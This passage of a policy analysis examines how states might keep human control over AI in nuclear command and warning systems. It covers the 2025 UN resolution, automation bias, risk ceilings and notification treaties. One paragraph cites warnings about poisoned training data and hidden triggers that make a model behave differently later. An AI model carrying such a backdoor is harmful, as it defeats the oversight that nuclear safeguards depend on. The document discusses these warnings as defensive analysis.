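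- In paragraph 1, the Assembly demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone.
- In paragraph 2, it urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this control and put it into practice, and that rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to report voluntarily on how they do this, as far as national security allows.
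- In paragraph 3, it stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures on the subject.
- In paragraph 4, it puts the subject on the agenda for its next session, in autumn 2026.

Paragraph 1 covers systems, whereas the 2022 paper covers actions and the US-China statement covers a decision. The United States counts attack warning as a function of NC3, so Paragraph 1 would cover American warning satellites and their software. But the resolution does not define NC3, so a government could leave out a commercial satellite network or an intelligence database, even if both fed the same display.

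"Oversight" is a weaker requirement than "involvement", which means doing part of the work. An officer oversees software by watching it run and being able to interrupt it. Northrop Grumman's filter could satisfy the resolution by running under supervision, but a strict reader of the 2022 paper might want a person to look at the tracks the filter discards.

The phrase "autonomously initiate decisions" is harder to interpret. It could rule out only a machine that launches weapons by itself, or it could also cover software that automatically calls an assessment conference, because the conference starts a process that can end in a launch. Under the broader reading, governments would have to put a person between the detection threshold and the first alert step. Paragraph 2 is also addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", which in UN documents usually means the five that the NPT recognises, so India,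 Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could argue that it does not apply to them.

The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for the text. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists six of them among the opponents (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

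In the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, the Russian delegate argued before the committee vote that states have no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations. The delegate also called the initiative premature and said that nuclear-armed states should discuss such sensitive matters mainly among themselves, together with other questions of strategic stability.

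France, Britain and the United States objected that the resolution left out AI's potential benefits for NC3, according to RSIS, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution covered only NC3 and not other risks from combining AI with nuclear weapons. Pakistan also pointed out that nuclear-armed states differ in how they manage these systems and how much they disclose.

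The French and British votes look odd because the preamble quotes their own promise on informing and executing decisions. It does not attribute that wording to the United States, which also signed the 2022 paper. Two countries without nuclear weapons shared the complaint about benefits, so it was not just an excuse. Australia voted for the resolution but wanted more balance, and Japan abstained over the same concern. The preamble welcomes AI that could help verify disarmament but does not mention better early warning, the benefit that supporters of AI in NC3 cite most often.

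RSIS suggests another motive, that nuclear-armed states wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. Another vote that day gives this some support. The Assembly also adopted a general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, and neither Britain nor France voted against it or abstained, so they apparently objected to the nuclear text in particular. The United States opposed both resolutions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that it had supported a similar general resolution a year earlier but now feared a "global governance regime" for AI.

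Russia's complaint about missing definitions is the most useful of these objections to a drafter. It is correct, and Switzerland, which voted in favour of the resolution, made a related point. It said in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that the text did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons. However, the lack of definitions is a reason to write them, and Russia gave no sign that it would help.

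Mexico had already made concessions to win broader support. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition during the consultations and that the nuclear-armed states had still refused to support it. The vaguer text won over none of those states, so this case offers little support for the usual argument that vagueness attracts signatures.

### Statements since the vote

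Lonergan quotes the Chinese government's account of Xi's meeting with Trump at the White House in September 2026, which affirms that "AI must be kept under human control". She thinks this echoes the 2024 statement. The new sentence covers all AI, but it does not mention nuclear weapons or any decision about them, and a government could claim to meet it with an off switch. It would be risky to treat the sentence as a renewal of the 2024 promise, particularly since the declaration that Xi, Trump and Putin issued in Shenzhen two months later did not mention AI.

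Mexico has continued its campaign. Luna (2026), in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, reports that the foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, spoke in Madrid on 3 November of an initiative to ensure that humans always take part in a decision to use weapons of mass destruction and that AI never makes it. The General Assembly's new session was under way, but he did not report a new vote. The initiative as he described it includes chemical and biological weapons, but it applies only to the decision to use them and so leaves out early warning, which Mexico's own resolution covers.

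On 4 December 2026, at the end of their first review conference, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons warned about AI in nuclear command, control, communication "and early warning systems" and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. By naming early warning, they avoided any argument over whether it belongs to NC3. But all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. None of the treaty's 75 parties has a nuclear warning system to which the declaration could apply.

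### Whether a person is a real check

All of these texts assume that a person who takes part in a decision can catch a machine's mistake. That did not happen in March 2003, during the Iraq war, when an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew made the decision to fire, as every one of the pledges would require, but they accepted the classification and shot the aircraft down, killing both men on board. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

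Experiments suggest that people can trust machines too little as well as too much, depending on how much they know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, in some cases with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

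The participants were members of the public with no nuclear training and nothing at stake, so the study can't show how often a warning officer would accept a false alarm. It does suggest that a short introductory course could make officers worse at judging a model's output, by giving them more confidence than their knowledge justifies.

People can also give a machine biased data and then trust its output. Schwartz and Horowitz cite VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Humans controlled the program throughout, but Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their suspicions. Its biased results contributed to the scare of 1983, when Soviet forces raised their readiness during a NATO nuclear exercise.

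Speed makes checking harder, and the US-China wording would not address that. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission and help it interpret large streams of data. Kimball worries that the pace this allows could weaken human oversight of decisions and the plans behind them. Shanahan expects that a real crisis may leave no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

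Schwartz and Horowitz's own experiments concern a different danger, that a government might remove human control on purpose. They surveyed British members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Everyone read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help. Each person was randomly assigned one of three versions of the threat: a vague one, an explicit nuclear threat that Russian leaders would carry out themselves, or an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system.

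Explicit nuclear threats were more believable than vague ones and made people more willing to give in. There was also some evidence in all three samples that automation made a threat more credible or more effective than an explicit threat without it, although Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence somewhat inconsistent. The reasoning is that the prospect of ruin would not stop a machine from carrying out the threat, so the other side can't count on it being withdrawn. Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use significantly more likely, but the politicians did not, which is discouraging because politicians would have to approve any agreement.

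Participants were reacting to a written scenario and did not face the consequences of defying Russia. The study also did not test whether people notice a machine's errors. But it gives a reason to value even a plain promise of human control. An automated launch system can frighten a rival only if the rival knows about it, and a government that had made the promise could not reveal such a system without admitting that it had broken its word. The promise would not constrain a government that kept its system secret.

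### Making the promise operational

A pledge that would survive the Patriot case has to describe what the human does. One possible clause would read:

> No party shall launch nuclear weapons in response to a warning of attack unless two conditions have been met since the warning. First, trained officers must have assessed the warning using data from each type of sensor, with time to do so and authority to reject any assessment made by software. Second, a human leader must then have decided how to respond to that attack.

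The clause names two human functions, assessing the warning and deciding on the response. A fuller version could list others, such as recommending an option and authenticating the order. Naming functions avoids arguments over what "critical" means and whether a particular network is part of NC3. It also allows software to filter tracks or draw maps, provided officers can still inspect what the software removed.

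"Time to do so" could be defined as a number of minutes. If officers need as long as Barrett and colleagues assume, 42 per cent of false alarms would still be unexplained after three minutes, roughly the time American warning teams have before their first report in Blair's timeline. The share would fall to 24 per cent after five minutes and 10 per cent after eight. A rule that made teams wait until minute six before reporting would leave the president five minutes instead of seven. If the rule applied only to the launch order, the review could continue while officers find the president and connect the call. The president would then lose time only if the review was still going on when he or she was ready to decide.

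The same number of minutes would not suit every country. Five minutes might be most of the warning that India or Pakistan would get, and a missile from a nearby submarine could leave the United States with little more than that. For short flights, a drafter could set the order of steps instead of a fixed time: officers examine the sensor data and record their own judgement, then the software displays its score, and only then may anyone recommend a launch. Recording their judgement first should make it easier for officers to notice when it differs from the software's score.

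To make such a judgement, officers need to see separately what the satellites and the radars have detected, which sensors are working, and what the software has discarded. They don't need every pixel from an infrared satellite, which would take too long to interpret. Petrov's doubts in 1983 came partly from knowing that the ground radars showed nothing. If the software had combined both sources into one score, he would have had less basis for doubting it.

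Officers must also be able to reject the software's output in practice. If they can accept its assessment by pressing a button but have to write a justification for overruling it, most will press the button when time is short. They also need protection from punishment for a careful decision. Blair claims that crews lost their jobs for taking too long over an alarm, which would give officers a reason to rush. The rule could let officers reject the software's conclusion but require them to pass on the sensor readings and report the disagreement, so that one tired officer cannot hide a real attack.

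Training can teach these habits and test whether the human check works. Let c be the share of real attacks that officers confirm after the software raises an alarm, and f the share of false alarms that they confirm. Their confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by c ÷ f. Officers who approve everything have c = f = 1, so their confirmation adds no evidence. If they confirm 99 per cent of real attacks and 10 per cent of false alarms, their confirmation multiplies the odds by 9.9.

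In the earlier invented example, a peacetime alarm meant a 1 per cent chance of an attack. If these officers confirmed the alarm, the chance would rise to about 9 per cent, still far too low for a launch. In a crisis, the same alarm meant a 91 per cent chance, which would fall to about 10 per cent if the officers rejected it. A human check is useful in this way only if the officers use evidence that the software has missed or misread.

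Exercises can measure both shares. Trainers would mix simulated attacks with false alarms in which the software was confidently wrong, and run some of these tests without the software for comparison. If a team correctly rejected 29 false alarms in a row, trainers could be 95 per cent confident that it rejects at least nine in ten of that kind. This is far more practical than measuring whether two sensors fail independently, which could take decades. The result would overstate the team's ability if the officers knew they were in an exercise, or if trainers used only familiar types of fault.

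The test could also show that officers make the system worse. If the software identified missiles almost perfectly and officers often overruled it when it was right, involving them more would cause more errors. This concern is reasonable because Horowitz and Kahn found that some people distrust AI. It justifies measuring c as well as f, and letting software do narrow jobs that it demonstrably does better. Whether the missiles justify nuclear war is a different kind of judgement, and accuracy scores don't determine who should make it.

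### Objections to the detail

A rival cannot see whether an officer looked at the radar data or just pressed a button. Most of the detailed clause is therefore unverifiable, though exercises and documents could give some evidence. The short promise is no easier to verify, since a launch looks the same from outside whoever or whatever ordered it. The detailed clause at least gives people inside the government something to enforce. An officer could refuse to skip a step, a legislature could ask for the exercise results, and an engineer could reject a display that showed only a fused score.

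The other common objection is that review slows the response, so a state could lose its weapons before using them. This matters little to Britain or France, whose submarines could still retaliate. But a state whose missiles sit in known silos would have to accept a greater risk of losing them in exchange for a lower risk of starting a war by mistake. A drafter could ease this problem by requiring every state to follow the sequence of steps and leaving longer review times to states that could still retaliate after an attack.

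Some strategists see short warning times as a reason to automate the response instead. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. If a rival is certain that such a system will retaliate even after a strike has killed the leadership, the rival has less reason to attack, and the leadership has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

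Perimeter may have had that effect, and it kept a human at the last step. But submarines and a clear line of succession offer much the same assurance without relying on a machine to detect that a government has been destroyed. Even experts who are relatively optimistic about AI in nuclear systems mostly want to keep humans in the decision. A drafter who wanted to permit something like Perimeter could let authority pass automatically to another official, but only after nuclear explosions had occurred, and only if that official remained free to refuse.

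Publishing the procedure could also help an attacker. If a state announced that its officers always took five minutes to review a warning, an enemy would know how long it had and could plan to jam a radar so that the review never finished. Governments could publish the functions, the sequence and the right to reject an output, because these reveal very little that an attacker could use. They could keep the review times and exercise results confidential, or share them only with the other parties.

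## Agreeing on a maximum risk of accidental launch

A government can keep its promise of human control and still launch by mistake, because the officers and the leader may all believe a false warning. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) therefore propose that states agree on a maximum probability of an accidental nuclear launch, for example 1 in 10,000,000 a year, and that each state decide how to stay below it. The same limit would apply to a system that runs on floppy disks and to one that uses the newest AI models, so negotiators would not have to define AI.

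A treaty limiting the risk of accidental launch would have to define "accidental". Saltini and Pan, who study nonproliferation at the James Martin Center, write of accidental, inadvertent and unintended launches without distinguishing between them. A launch on a false alarm is still authorised, so the treaty would do better to count both unauthorised launches and launches ordered in response to an attack that was not happening.

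### The model in reactor safety

The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators at first required several redundant safety features against accidents they could foresee, but did not explicitly consider how likely each accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced probabilistic risk assessment, which maps the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates how often each would happen. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, investigators recommended using the method more widely. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in 1,000,000 years of a reactor's operation.

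The method uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to its possible causes. If any one of several unlikely causes would be enough to produce the failure, the probability of the failure is roughly the sum of their probabilities. If several causes must occur together, it is the product of their probabilities, provided the causes are independent. Analysts often use a fault tree to estimate the probability at one branch of an event tree.

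The nuclear industry also pressed for performance-based rules, which set a result and leave the method to the operator. In the commission's example, a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically. These rules became more useful as companies designed new kinds of reactors that did not need many of the traditional safety features. Saltini and Pan expect the same advantage with AI, because nuclear-armed states will use it differently and new models will fail in ways that no list of prohibited features anticipated.

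The American armed forces already work to limits of this kind. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites a Pentagon safety standard, MIL-STD-882, that defines thresholds for acceptable risk. The rules for warhead design are an even closer precedent. Since 1968, American designers have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below 1 in 1,000,000,000 over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and below 1 in 1,000,000 if the warhead is in an accident such as a fire. It would therefore be hard for the Pentagon to object to numerical limits in principle. However, the behaviour of a government that believes it is under attack is far harder to analyse than the locks in a warhead.

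### A false warning, step by step

Saltini and Pan describe an event tree that starts with AI software hallucinating threat data, which means confidently reporting something that is not there. Other systems may correct the data automatically, or operators may catch the mistake by checking the original sensor readings. If both safeguards fail, the false data move on and someone prepares strike recommendations from them. The article gives no probabilities for these branches, so the following figures are invented:

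- The system produces 2 false attack assessments a year.
- Automatic checks miss 1 in 100 of them.
- Operators accept 1 in 10 of those that the checks miss.
- A leader who receives a false assessment orders a launch 1 time in 100.

Multiplying them gives the expected number of accidental launches a year:

2 × 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 2/100,000

This rate, one launch in 50,000 years, is 200 times the ceiling. A fault tree could supply the figure for the automatic checks. For instance, the checks might fail because the second sensor is also wrong or because the software that compares the sensors has crashed. If each happens 1 time in 200, the checks fail about 1 time in 100.

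The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Case | False assessments a year | Checks miss | Operators accept | Leader launches | Launches per 100,000 years | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Operators trust the software too much | 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Better software, but the same excess of trust | 1 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
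| Leader hardly ever launches on a warning | 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

In the third row, engineers have halved both the number of false assessments and the share that the checks miss. The risk is still higher than at the start, because automation bias has made operators five times as likely to accept a false assessment. The best argument for measuring the outcome is that a simple pledge of human control would not distinguish between the rows, since a human makes the decision in all of them.

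The last row meets the ceiling without any change to the software. A state could come close to it by giving up launch on warning, and for many states this would be cheaper and more certain than making every safeguard in the chain many times better. A numerical ceiling might therefore work as an indirect ban on launch on warning, which some governments would see as a reason to refuse it.

Another reason is that states may already be over the ceiling. Even the lowest figure in Barrett and colleagues' ranges for an American or Russian launch on a false alarm was 0.001 per cent a year, or 1 in 100,000. Two states that each just met the ceiling would have a combined risk of 2 in 10,000,000, 50 times lower. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a state signing such a treaty would have to change its existing system before adding any AI.

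The stakes justify a ceiling this strict. It is only ten times lower than the reactor benchmark, though a nuclear war could kill vastly more people than a reactor accident. If an accidental launch led to a war that killed 100 million people, a state exactly at the ceiling would still cause an average of ten deaths a year. At 0.9 per cent a year, the higher of the two medians that Barrett and colleagues calculated, the average would be 900,000.

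### Thirty million years without a launch

Nobody could show that a state was below the ceiling by waiting to see whether it launched. If accidental launches happen at random with an average rate of r a year, the probability of seeing none in N years is e^(−rN). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below a limit, an observer needs a launch-free record so long that a system exactly at the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing it. This requires rN to be about 3:

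N = 3 ÷ (1/10,000,000) = 30,000,000 system-years

If the warning systems of all nine nuclear-armed states counted as equivalent, they would together need more than three million years. The systems would also have to stay the same throughout, but SciTec advertises that it can update American warning software continuously.

Engineers can't run a reactor for a million years to measure its accident rate, so they test the parts and combine the results. Much of the invented event tree could be tested the same way. If the automatic checks caught every one of about 300 simulated false assessments, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 100. Trainers could test the operators' figure with 29 exercises. Bringing the starting case down to the ceiling would require checks that miss no more than 1 in 20,000, and testers would need about 60,000 simulations to show that.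 Computers can easily run that many, but the value of the result would depend on how realistic the simulated faults were.

The leader's branch can't be tested in the same way, because a president in an exercise knows that the missiles are not real, and there will never be 300 genuine cases to count. If the leader launched one time in three, the average that Barrett and colleagues assumed for calm periods, the total in the invented example would rise from 2 launches per 100,000 years to about 67. A government could lower this total by assuming a calmer leader, and no inspector could disprove that assumption.

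The history of nuclear power gives reason for caution about calculated risks. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 both released large amounts of radioactive material. That is roughly one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years, 100 times the American benchmark. The United States regulated neither plant, so these accidents do not show that the benchmark failed where it applied. But a treaty on nuclear weapons would also have to cover states with very different safety practices.

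American regulators found it more practical to set a limit on damage to a reactor's core, which comes before a large release and is more frequent because most damaged cores do not lead to one. They aim to keep the chance of core damage below about 1 in 10,000 a year. Nuclear-armed states could likewise cap the number of false alarms that reach a conference on whether an attack is under way. Three years without a false alarm at that level would be enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average was below one a year. But officers might then hesitate to call a conference for fear of spoiling their country's record, and an early conference is one of the easiest safeguards to use. It would be better to count only the false alarms that the conference failed to dismiss and that led to higher readiness or a call to the leader.

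### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is the chance of a failure given that the earlier failures have happened. The operators' 1 in 10 has to apply to the false assessments that fooled the automatic checks, which are probably the most convincing ones. If trainers measured it on ordinary false alarms, the calculated risk would be too low.

Some faults also defeat several safeguards at once. Suppose that 1 in 100 false assessments comes from a fault that misleads both the automatic checks and the operators, perhaps because both rely on the same corrupted data. These faults alone would add 2 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 20 launches per 100,000 years, ten times the original total. Their contribution would stay below the ceiling only if they caused fewer than 1 in 200,000 false assessments. With two false assessments a year, no military could confirm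 such a low rate from experience.

AI may make it more likely that several safeguards fail for the same reason. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) reports on tabletop exercises with experts from the five recognised nuclear powers, who stressed the value of separate warning systems that do not all depend on the same AI data. Officers who trained on the same simulations as the software could also share its blind spots.

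Operators' error rates also vary over time. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could amplify people's cognitive blind spots and overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. A yearly average can hide this. Suppose a state is in a grave crisis for 1 per cent of the year, less than four days, during which its operators accept 1 in 2 of the false assessments that pass the checks and its leader launches on 1 in 5 of those. The crisis days would contribute as much risk as the rest of the year. A limit that applied to each day, including crisis days, would prevent a government from offsetting a dangerous week with 51 quiet ones, which a yearly limit allows.

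A deliberate attack is harder still to include, because an attacker chooses when and how a system fails. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) warns of false inputs, corrupted training data, and hidden triggers that make an apparently harmless model behave differently later. Automatic checks that miss 1 in 100 random errors might miss every error an attacker designed to pass them. A separate memo from the Federation recommends simulated attacks on the software and its operators, and tests with people who are tired, distracted or under pressure. These would find weaknesses, but they would not give the probability that an enemy tries to exploit one.

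An event tree also assigns no risk to events that nobody thought to include. In 1979 a training tape got into the live warning system, an event that an analyst a year earlier might well have left out. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, complain that current AI assessments often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions, without seriously trying to cover the ways a system could cause harm. They want to correct this by adapting the reactor engineers' methods. However, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a page from a project on the same approach, concludes that AI risk assessment must rely more on analytical models, theory and expert testimony than most popular methods do. That may be unavoidable, but experts cannot easily distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 from a risk of 1 in 100,000 by judgement.

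### Secrecy and the risk of missing an attack

Each government would have to calculate its own risk, since it would not give rivals the data. Saltini (2025) points out in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that most information about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is classified and that states build their systems differently. A foreign inspector would need to know how often warnings fail, how the checks work and how officers behave under stress, and an enemy could use the same information to plan a deception. A government could publish only the final figure, but others would have little reason to believe it.

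A government may want its rivals to think that it is accident-prone. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which an automated nuclear threat raised the perceived chance of mistaken Russian nuclear use by more than 13 percentage points, compared with a threat under full human control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear could help a state trying to make others back down. Such a state would lose some of that leverage if it credibly promised to keep the risk of accidents tiny.

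Another gap in the ceiling is that it limits only mistaken launches. American officials describe the task of NC3 as "always/never", meaning the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work without authorisation. A warning system that never reported anything would meet the ceiling but be useless. Military planners would therefore ask how many more attacks the system would miss if its risk of false alarms were lowered. A state that could retaliate after any strike might accept a large increase, but one with vulnerable missiles would probably also want a limit on missed attacks. It might be unable to meet both limits with its existing sensors.

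### How Saltini and Pan answer the difficulties

Saltini and Pan anticipate several of these objections. They accept that probabilistic risk assessment does not account well for human behaviour, organisations and safety culture, and that regulators keep some prescriptive rules because they cannot always define a measurable result. They also want to retain defence in depth, which means using several layers of safeguards that are very unlikely to fail together. Reactor regulators found that these layers worked better when combined with estimates of risk than on their own.

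They argue for using probabilities partly because the alternatives are no better. Engineers cannot trace every fault in a black-box model, so a rule requiring this would fail. A ban on a type of software is very hard to verify and may not reduce the risk. These objections are fair, but officers can at least enforce a rule within their own government that they must see each sensor's data separately, while nobody can enforce a number that depends on guessing what a leader would do.

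They also say that states may find they cannot estimate the risk with confidence, or that even the lowest achievable risk is unacceptable. They think the effort would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. This is a good argument for doing the research but a weaker one for a treaty limit, since a government that could not estimate its risk could neither show that it was complying nor be caught breaking the rule.

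### Promising not to add to the risk

The ceiling was meant to serve a broader goal, that AI in nuclear command and control should not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use. States could adopt the goal without the number. They would then need to compare the risk before and after adding AI, which is easier than measuring either one. If the software does not affect how the leader decides, the leader's branch is the same in both cases and cancels out:

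new risk ÷ old risk = (1/2) × (1/2) × 5 = 1.25

In the third row of the table, the software halves the false assessments and the misses, but operators accept false assessments five times as often. The risk therefore rises by a quarter, and the state would have to fix the problem before using the software. Testers could measure all three ratios with recorded tracks and exercises. The comparison would not work for a system that briefs the leader, because such a system is meant to influence the leader's decision, the one branch that nobody can measure.

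The pledge would also let each state keep its current level of risk, so a country with a safe system would face a much stricter test than one with a dangerous system. States would also argue over which baseline to use. The Federation of American Scientists recommends checking whether changes in doctrine, organisation or simpler technology could bring the same benefits with less risk. Some AI that improved on the existing system would still fail the test if it were compared with the best of these alternatives.

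American law already sets a limit of this kind, but without a number. The defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year made it national policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Participants at a Federation of American Scientists workshop in February 2025 knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging where AI could be used in NC3. The policy therefore had no published test, so an official could claim to have followed it after almost any change.

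Saltini's 2025 paper suggests a different principle, that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. Taken literally, this allows no risk and would exclude any AI that could influence a launch. A narrower version could require that no single AI failure be enough to cause a launch, and that at least one safeguard against a launch not depend on AI. This would be easier to check than a probability, because an engineer could trace where each model's output goes. But it would not limit how often the other safeguards fail.

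### When to suspend the use of a model

Saltini had earlier proposed a threshold that did not depend on calculating the probability of a launch. Her 2023 report sets out a framework for profiling the risk of each use of AI. One half concerns the technology: how transparent the model is, how well it performs and adapts to different tasks, how it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. Reliability includes hallucinations, security and alignment, meaning whether the model's behaviour matches human values. The other half concerns where in NC3 the model works and how much it does without supervision. She ranks the possible uses by their impact:

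| Impact | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring the condition of equipment, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying preparations for a launch, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

On this basis she called for the five recognised nuclear powers to impose a moratorium on putting the most advanced deep-learning models, particularly language models, into the highest-risk parts of NC3. The moratorium would last until the models were "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks had been solved. She left the scoring system for others to develop, so the report does not define when a model becomes too risky.

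Early-warning software is the hardest case to place. The report ranks sensor data analysis as moderate, but it also says that using an opaque image-recognition model prone to hallucinations to analyse satellite images would be high risk. The overall rating depends largely on how officials combine the ratings for the task and the model. If they added up points, a model with excellent performance might be allowed to recommend a nuclear response that nobody could explain. Setting a minimum standard for each level of impact would avoid this. For example, states could bar models from suggesting courses of action if people cannot trace their reasoning, however well they score in tests.

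The condition for ending the moratorium is also very hard to meet. Saltini wrote in 2025 that no technique could make large, complex models interpretable without some loss of performance. If "entirely interpretable" requires a full account of how a model reaches each output, the moratorium could become a permanent ban. To keep the moratorium temporary, its drafters would have to state what evidence would end it and set a date for reviewing that evidence.

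In their later article, Saltini and Pan are sceptical of rules like this one. They class excluding certain types of frontier AI as a prescriptive commitment, which may look categorical but does not guarantee a low risk. The two approaches suit different software, though. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which concerns AI in general, recommends conservative limits where reliable risk estimates are missing, set several levels before the point of danger. That reasoning supports a moratorium on models that advise a leader in a crisis. It is less convincing for a filter on satellite tracks, because engineers can measure the filter's errors and a ban might keep an older system with more false alarms in use.

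### Regular reviews instead of a number

Proposals from 2026 favour repeated reviews over a numerical limit. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) discusses a declaration that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders adopted in Rome on 16 July. The declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. Each government could decide for itself what "reckless" covers, which is also the weakness of "critical" in the 2022 promise of human control. A test of whether AI had increased the risk of accidental launch would make "reckless" somewhat more precise.

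The declaration also calls for fail-safe reviews, in which a government examines how its nuclear systems could fail or come under someone else's control. The European Leadership Network wants states to repeat these reviews as AI changes, and to check whether data could be corrupted and whether people can still interrupt automated processes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the reviews to be independent, and warns that older ones may have relied on assumptions that AI undermines, such as that engineers can adequately test a technology before using it.

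A review of this kind could include an event tree without anyone having to defend a figure of 1 in 10,000,000. The reviewers would estimate each branch with and without the AI, look for causes that could defeat several safeguards at once, and tell their government which part of the chain was weakest. The government could tell foreign governments the date of the review, the functions it covered and whether it had led to any changes, without needing to share the estimates. Foreign governments would need far more information than this to verify a ceiling.

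## Agreeing on when to notify, consult and share warning data

A pledge of human control and a ceiling on accidental risk regulate what happens inside a state's command system, where rivals can see very little. Governments have had more success with agreements about what they tell each other. These agreements list the events that oblige one government to contact another, without stating the threshold for nuclear use. Some have worked for decades, and the United States and Russia apparently still exchange notices under one now that New START has expired.

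### Five precedents

| Agreement | Trigger | Deadline | Channel | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet accident measures, 1971 | Unidentified objects on warning systems, signs of interference with those systems, an unexplained nuclear incident, or a planned launch towards the other country | Immediately, or in advance for a planned launch | Hotline for urgent messages | No end date; notices mostly confidential |
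| US-Soviet prevention of nuclear war, 1973 | Relations that seem to risk a nuclear war | Immediately | None specified | No end date; failed to prompt consultation in its first crisis |
| US-Soviet launch notification, 1988 | Any planned launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours before | Risk reduction centres | Apparently still in use |
| US-Russian joint data exchange centre, 2000 | Missile launches that either side's warning system detects | Continuous | Shared centre in Moscow | Never opened |
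| China-Russia launch notification, 2009 | Planned launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets | Before the launch | Between the two governments | Renewed in 2020 for ten years |

The 1971 agreement comes closest to a rule about early warning. Its clause on warning systems applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries, so each government judges for itself whether it must notify the other. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of launch notifications for the Pacific Forum research institute, reports that the United States had proposed notices of interference with early warning.

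Read literally, the clause would not have covered the American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. A training tape and a failed chip made missiles appear on the screens, so no sensor had detected an object and nobody had interfered with the warning systems. Moscow was still worried, and documents published by the National Security Archive show that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter after news of the 1979 alarm got out. The clause is also awkward to follow during an alarm, because officers would have to notify the government they suspect of attacking them.

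The 1973 agreement obliges the two governments to consult urgently if relations between them, or with other countries, seem to risk a nuclear war. Four months after signing it, the United States put its forces on higher alert during the Arab-Israeli war without consulting Moscow first, although the two leaders were exchanging messages at the time. The trigger is so broad that a government can always decide it hasn't been met. Consultation also takes longer than a missile's flight, so the duty is better suited to a crisis lasting days than to a warning lasting minutes.

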